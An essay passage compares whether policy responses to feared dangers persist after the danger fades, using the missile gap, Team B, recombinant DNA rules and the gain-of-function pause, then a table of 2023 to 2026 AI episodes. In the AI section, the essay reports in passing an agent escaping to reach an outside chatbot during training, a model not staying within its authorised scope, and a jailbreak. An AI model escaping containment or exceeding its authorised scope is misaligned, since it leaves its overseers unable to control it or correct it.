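John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that there was a missile gap. His Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he learned the claim was wrong after about three weeks in office. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reports that he told reporters so in February 1961, and that the White House announced that nobody could yet conclude the gap had disappeared. In late March, according to Time's *Action in the E Ring*, Kennedy asked for 150 more Minuteman ICBMs and 10 more Polaris submarines, which would bring the Polaris fleet to 29.

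The CIA (1975) credits agents, intercepted communications and photographs with closing the "information gap" in late 1961. The new estimate was about 90% lower than the previous year's forecast.

McNamara did not cut the building programme to match the lower estimate. Around the time of that estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles by 1967. The United States built almost exactly that. McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) lists 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 submarines with 656 Polaris launchers. The planned submarine fleet grew from 29 to 41 in the same year that the estimated threat shrank, although part of that increase came from planning further ahead.

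In December 1963, budget director Gordon wrote in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that strategic forces were reaching a level where further additions served "no useful purpose". By his figures, a force with 950 Minuteman missiles would destroy 82% of Soviet industry under expected conditions, and adding 450 more would raise this to only 90%.

#### Was it a ratchet?

The missile gap looks like the clearest ratchet of the four historical cases here, but three facts complicate it.

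McNamara refused to build many more missiles. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, and he recommended 1,887. He would probably have found it harder to refuse if the old estimates of Soviet missiles had still stood. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with allowing policymakers "to shift gears". This seems true of the missiles they were still considering, but not of those they had already decided to build.

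The Soviet force also grew. A later estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, within the 200 to 400 McNamara had forecast. But he had planned about 850 American ICBMs for the same date, roughly four for every Soviet launcher.

The decision to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles may have had little to do with any estimate. McNamara maintained that he had calculated what America would need seven years ahead to retaliate after a Soviet attack. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought McNamara had picked 1,000 as a number Congress would find "acceptably large", according to a passage quoted on Arms Control Wonk (2011). If Bundy was right, the alarm influenced policy mostly by changing what Congress expected, and correcting the estimate did not reverse that change. This is close to Higgs's point about beliefs.

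In the interview held by the National Security Archive, McNamara conceded that "we were wrong" about how much the Soviet Union would build, and that the West had more weapons than it needed. He added that this excess eventually prompted a massive Soviet build-up. A competitive response to a false alarm can therefore create the kind of threat that was feared, which a mistaken restriction would not normally do.

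### Team B

American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s, then underestimated how many the Soviet Union would deploy in the late 1960s. Critics accused the CIA of complacency, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders review the same secret evidence. One panel, Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the agencies had paid too much attention to hardware and too little to Soviet intentions. It believed the Soviet Union intended to win a nuclear war if one came.

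Some of Team B's conclusions were badly wrong. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. It also thought the Soviet Union could have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number.

The response did not rise straight away. President Carter took office weeks after the panel reported and cancelled the B-1 bomber in June 1977. Military spending rose quickly only around the end of the decade, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iranian hostage crisis, and grew by roughly half in real terms between 1980 and 1985. Members of Team B and their allies had argued for an increase in the meantime, so the panel may have influenced the thinking behind it, but other events would have pushed spending up anyway.

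In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. American military budgets kept rising for about two more years, then fell, first because Congress worried about the deficit and later because the Cold War ended. By the late 1990s they were back near their 1980 level in real terms, so spending did reverse, though slowly. Congress has to approve the military budget every year, so it could cut spending without anyone having to admit that the earlier estimates were wrong.

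### Two restrictions on biology

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned six kinds of experiment and required laboratories to conduct the others under one of four levels of containment.

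Researchers then measured the danger and found that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly outside the laboratory. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the strain was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and in 1982 it replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review.

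Most of the individual restrictions are gone, but institutions that receive NIH money for this research must still follow the guidelines and keep a local biosafety committee. The national advisory committee later reviewed early proposals for human gene therapy, so regulators of that technology started with an existing procedure.

The measurements were real, but a less charitable reading is that NIH found it easier to act on them because almost everyone with influence wanted the restrictions relaxed. Scientists wanted to do the experiments and held most of the seats on the committee that advised NIH, and companies wanted to sell the results.

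#### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread between mammals through the air. Alarm about this research had begun in 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, but the government paused funding only after several accidents at its own laboratories in the summer of 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. Officials, like OpenAI in 2026, seem to have responded more to accidents than to warnings.

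The pause stopped 21 NIH projects, and the agency later exempted about half of them. NIH ended it in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. No experiment had shown that the research was safe, and a long assessment of risks and benefits, commissioned for the review, left the main disagreements unresolved. The pause ended because its original terms allowed that once officials had a new policy.

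The new procedure was much milder than the pause, and the department applied it to only a handful of projects in its first five years. Officials widened the rules in 2024, after the Covid pandemic, and in May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. His order defined that research broadly enough to cover many more germs than the three in the original pause. A pandemic that killed millions of people, and that some officials blamed on a laboratory, would probably have led to a wider ban even without the 2014 pause, so the wider scope may not show that the response built on the earlier one.

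### What allows a response to fall

New measurements alone were not enough to change policy. The September 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles decisively corrected earlier ones, but no rule tied the number of American missiles to the number of Soviet ones. The recombinant DNA results had more effect because NIH could rewrite its own guidelines without a new law. In the gain-of-function case, officials could also change the rules themselves, but they had no decisive measurement, and they replaced the pause with a procedure.

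When a restriction has an expiry date, policymakers must decide whether to renew it, and they can decide either way. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA work. It extended the moratorium once while a panel of residents studied the question, then replaced it in February 1977 with a local law that allowed the research under conditions.

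Who gains from the response matters at least as much. The people bound by a restriction are usually well informed and keen to have it lifted. A weapons programme creates jobs and contracts, and the people who hold them want it to continue. An official who cancels it also takes the blame if the threat turns out to be real. On this reasoning, competitive responses should ratchet more than restrictive ones. The four cases are consistent with that but are too few to establish it.

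### The AI record

| Episode | Alarm | Response | Reversed? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Models might help with weapons and cyberattacks or evade control | Compulsory reports to the government | Yes, by a new president after 15 months | A federal testing centre, and the computing threshold in California's law |
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent (2025) | Developers could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Extra safeguards from launch | Not publicly | The safeguards |
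| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Strong hacking ability | Release to a limited group | Partly, since Anthropic sold a later model to the public with hacking safeguards | Vetted access to less protected models |
| Fable 5 directive (June 2026) | Amazon's jailbreak | Export controls that took two models offline | Yes, after 18 days | The Commerce Department's claimed power to reimpose controls, and Anthropic's promises |
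| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | General worry about hacking | Launch limited to about 20 partners | Yes, after 13 days | No formal power |
| OpenAI's first pause (summer 2026) | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks without some training, and longer for the largest run | Yes | Monitoring of training and tests that use tools |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Possible, then confirmed, Critical hacking ability | Delay, then limits on hacking functions | The delay, yes | The limits, and monitoring of all tool use |
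| US-first testing (September 2026) | American systems needed securing before foreign partners got new models | Request to keep models from UK AISI | Yes, after 17 days | No published rule |
| OpenAI's second pause (September 2026) | An agent reached an outside chatbot | 11 days without reinforcement learning | Yes | No live internet access during frontier training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (autumn 2026) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No October release | Not by 18 November | The hold itself |

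Anthropic's six-week training delay is missing because the company has not tied it to a finding.

Officials or developers lifted six of the ten measures completely. In four of those six cases, a power, a procedure or a narrower limit remained, much as paperwork remained after the ban ended in each of the two biology cases.

However, three responses ended while the danger, as far as anyone could tell, remained. Trump revoked Biden's order while models were improving quickly. The White House dropped its limits on GPT-5.6, and later its request about UK AISI, without any public finding that the models were less dangerous than it had thought. These cases are evidence against a ratchet, in which the response would persist even after the danger had gone.

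The government's later responses weren't reliably stricter either. Trump's June 2026 order asked less of developers than Biden's had, and compliance was voluntary, even though models had become far better at hacking. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, a more serious finding than Amazon's jailbreak, but the Commerce Department is not known to have issued any order about it.

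The best evidence that the Fable 5 order had a carry-over effect is that OpenAI accepted tight limits on GPT-5.6 in June, two weeks after the order. The order had lapsed by the time those limits ended, but developers now know what an export-control letter can do, and so do the officials who might send one. That knowledge would count as a residue in Higgs's sense, even though no statute records it.

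#### Did the danger rise too?

OpenAI's two pauses look more like a ratchet. It stopped more of its work in September than in August, even though the September escape was smaller, and each pause left a permanent control behind. But by September OpenAI had learned that its first repairs had missed something, which is a good reason to react more strongly. The controls may also be worth keeping after the repairs, so their permanence doesn't by itself show that OpenAI overreacted.

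A more general difficulty is that AI models keep getting better at the things people worry about. If the danger doubles and the response doubles, the response is proportionate, but an outside observer could mistake it for a ratchet. UK AISI's tests suggest that hacking ability rose steeply during 2026. In the spring, the best model took over a poorly defended network in only some of its attempts. Later in the year, two models took over a hardened network in every run they completed. Over that period, a response that stayed the same would have shrunk relative to the danger.

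We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart when danger rises steadily. We need cases in which the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and there have been very few in AI. If Anthropic's tests are right, Fable 5 is one, and the government lifted its controls within three weeks. But it first won promises from Anthropic, so its decision doesn't show that evidence alone would have been enough.

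The record also contains almost nothing that could test a competitive ratchet. The request about UK AISI is the only entry that treats a model as a national asset, and it was easy to drop. In the 1961 case, the lasting results were missiles and submarines, which took years to build and depended on factories and crews. The AI equivalents would be military systems, government computing projects and long contracts, and officials have not yet publicly justified a large one by citing a particular evaluation. Higgs's ratchets also took years to appear, and most of these episodes happened within eight months.

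The protections against biological misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025 may become the best test of whether there is a ratchet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly eased the concern behind them, yet neither company is publicly known to have loosened its safeguards as a result. That is reasonable for now, since the trial was not conclusive and newer models are more capable. If trials with current models also found little benefit to beginners and the companies still kept every filter, the evidence for a ratchet would be much stronger.
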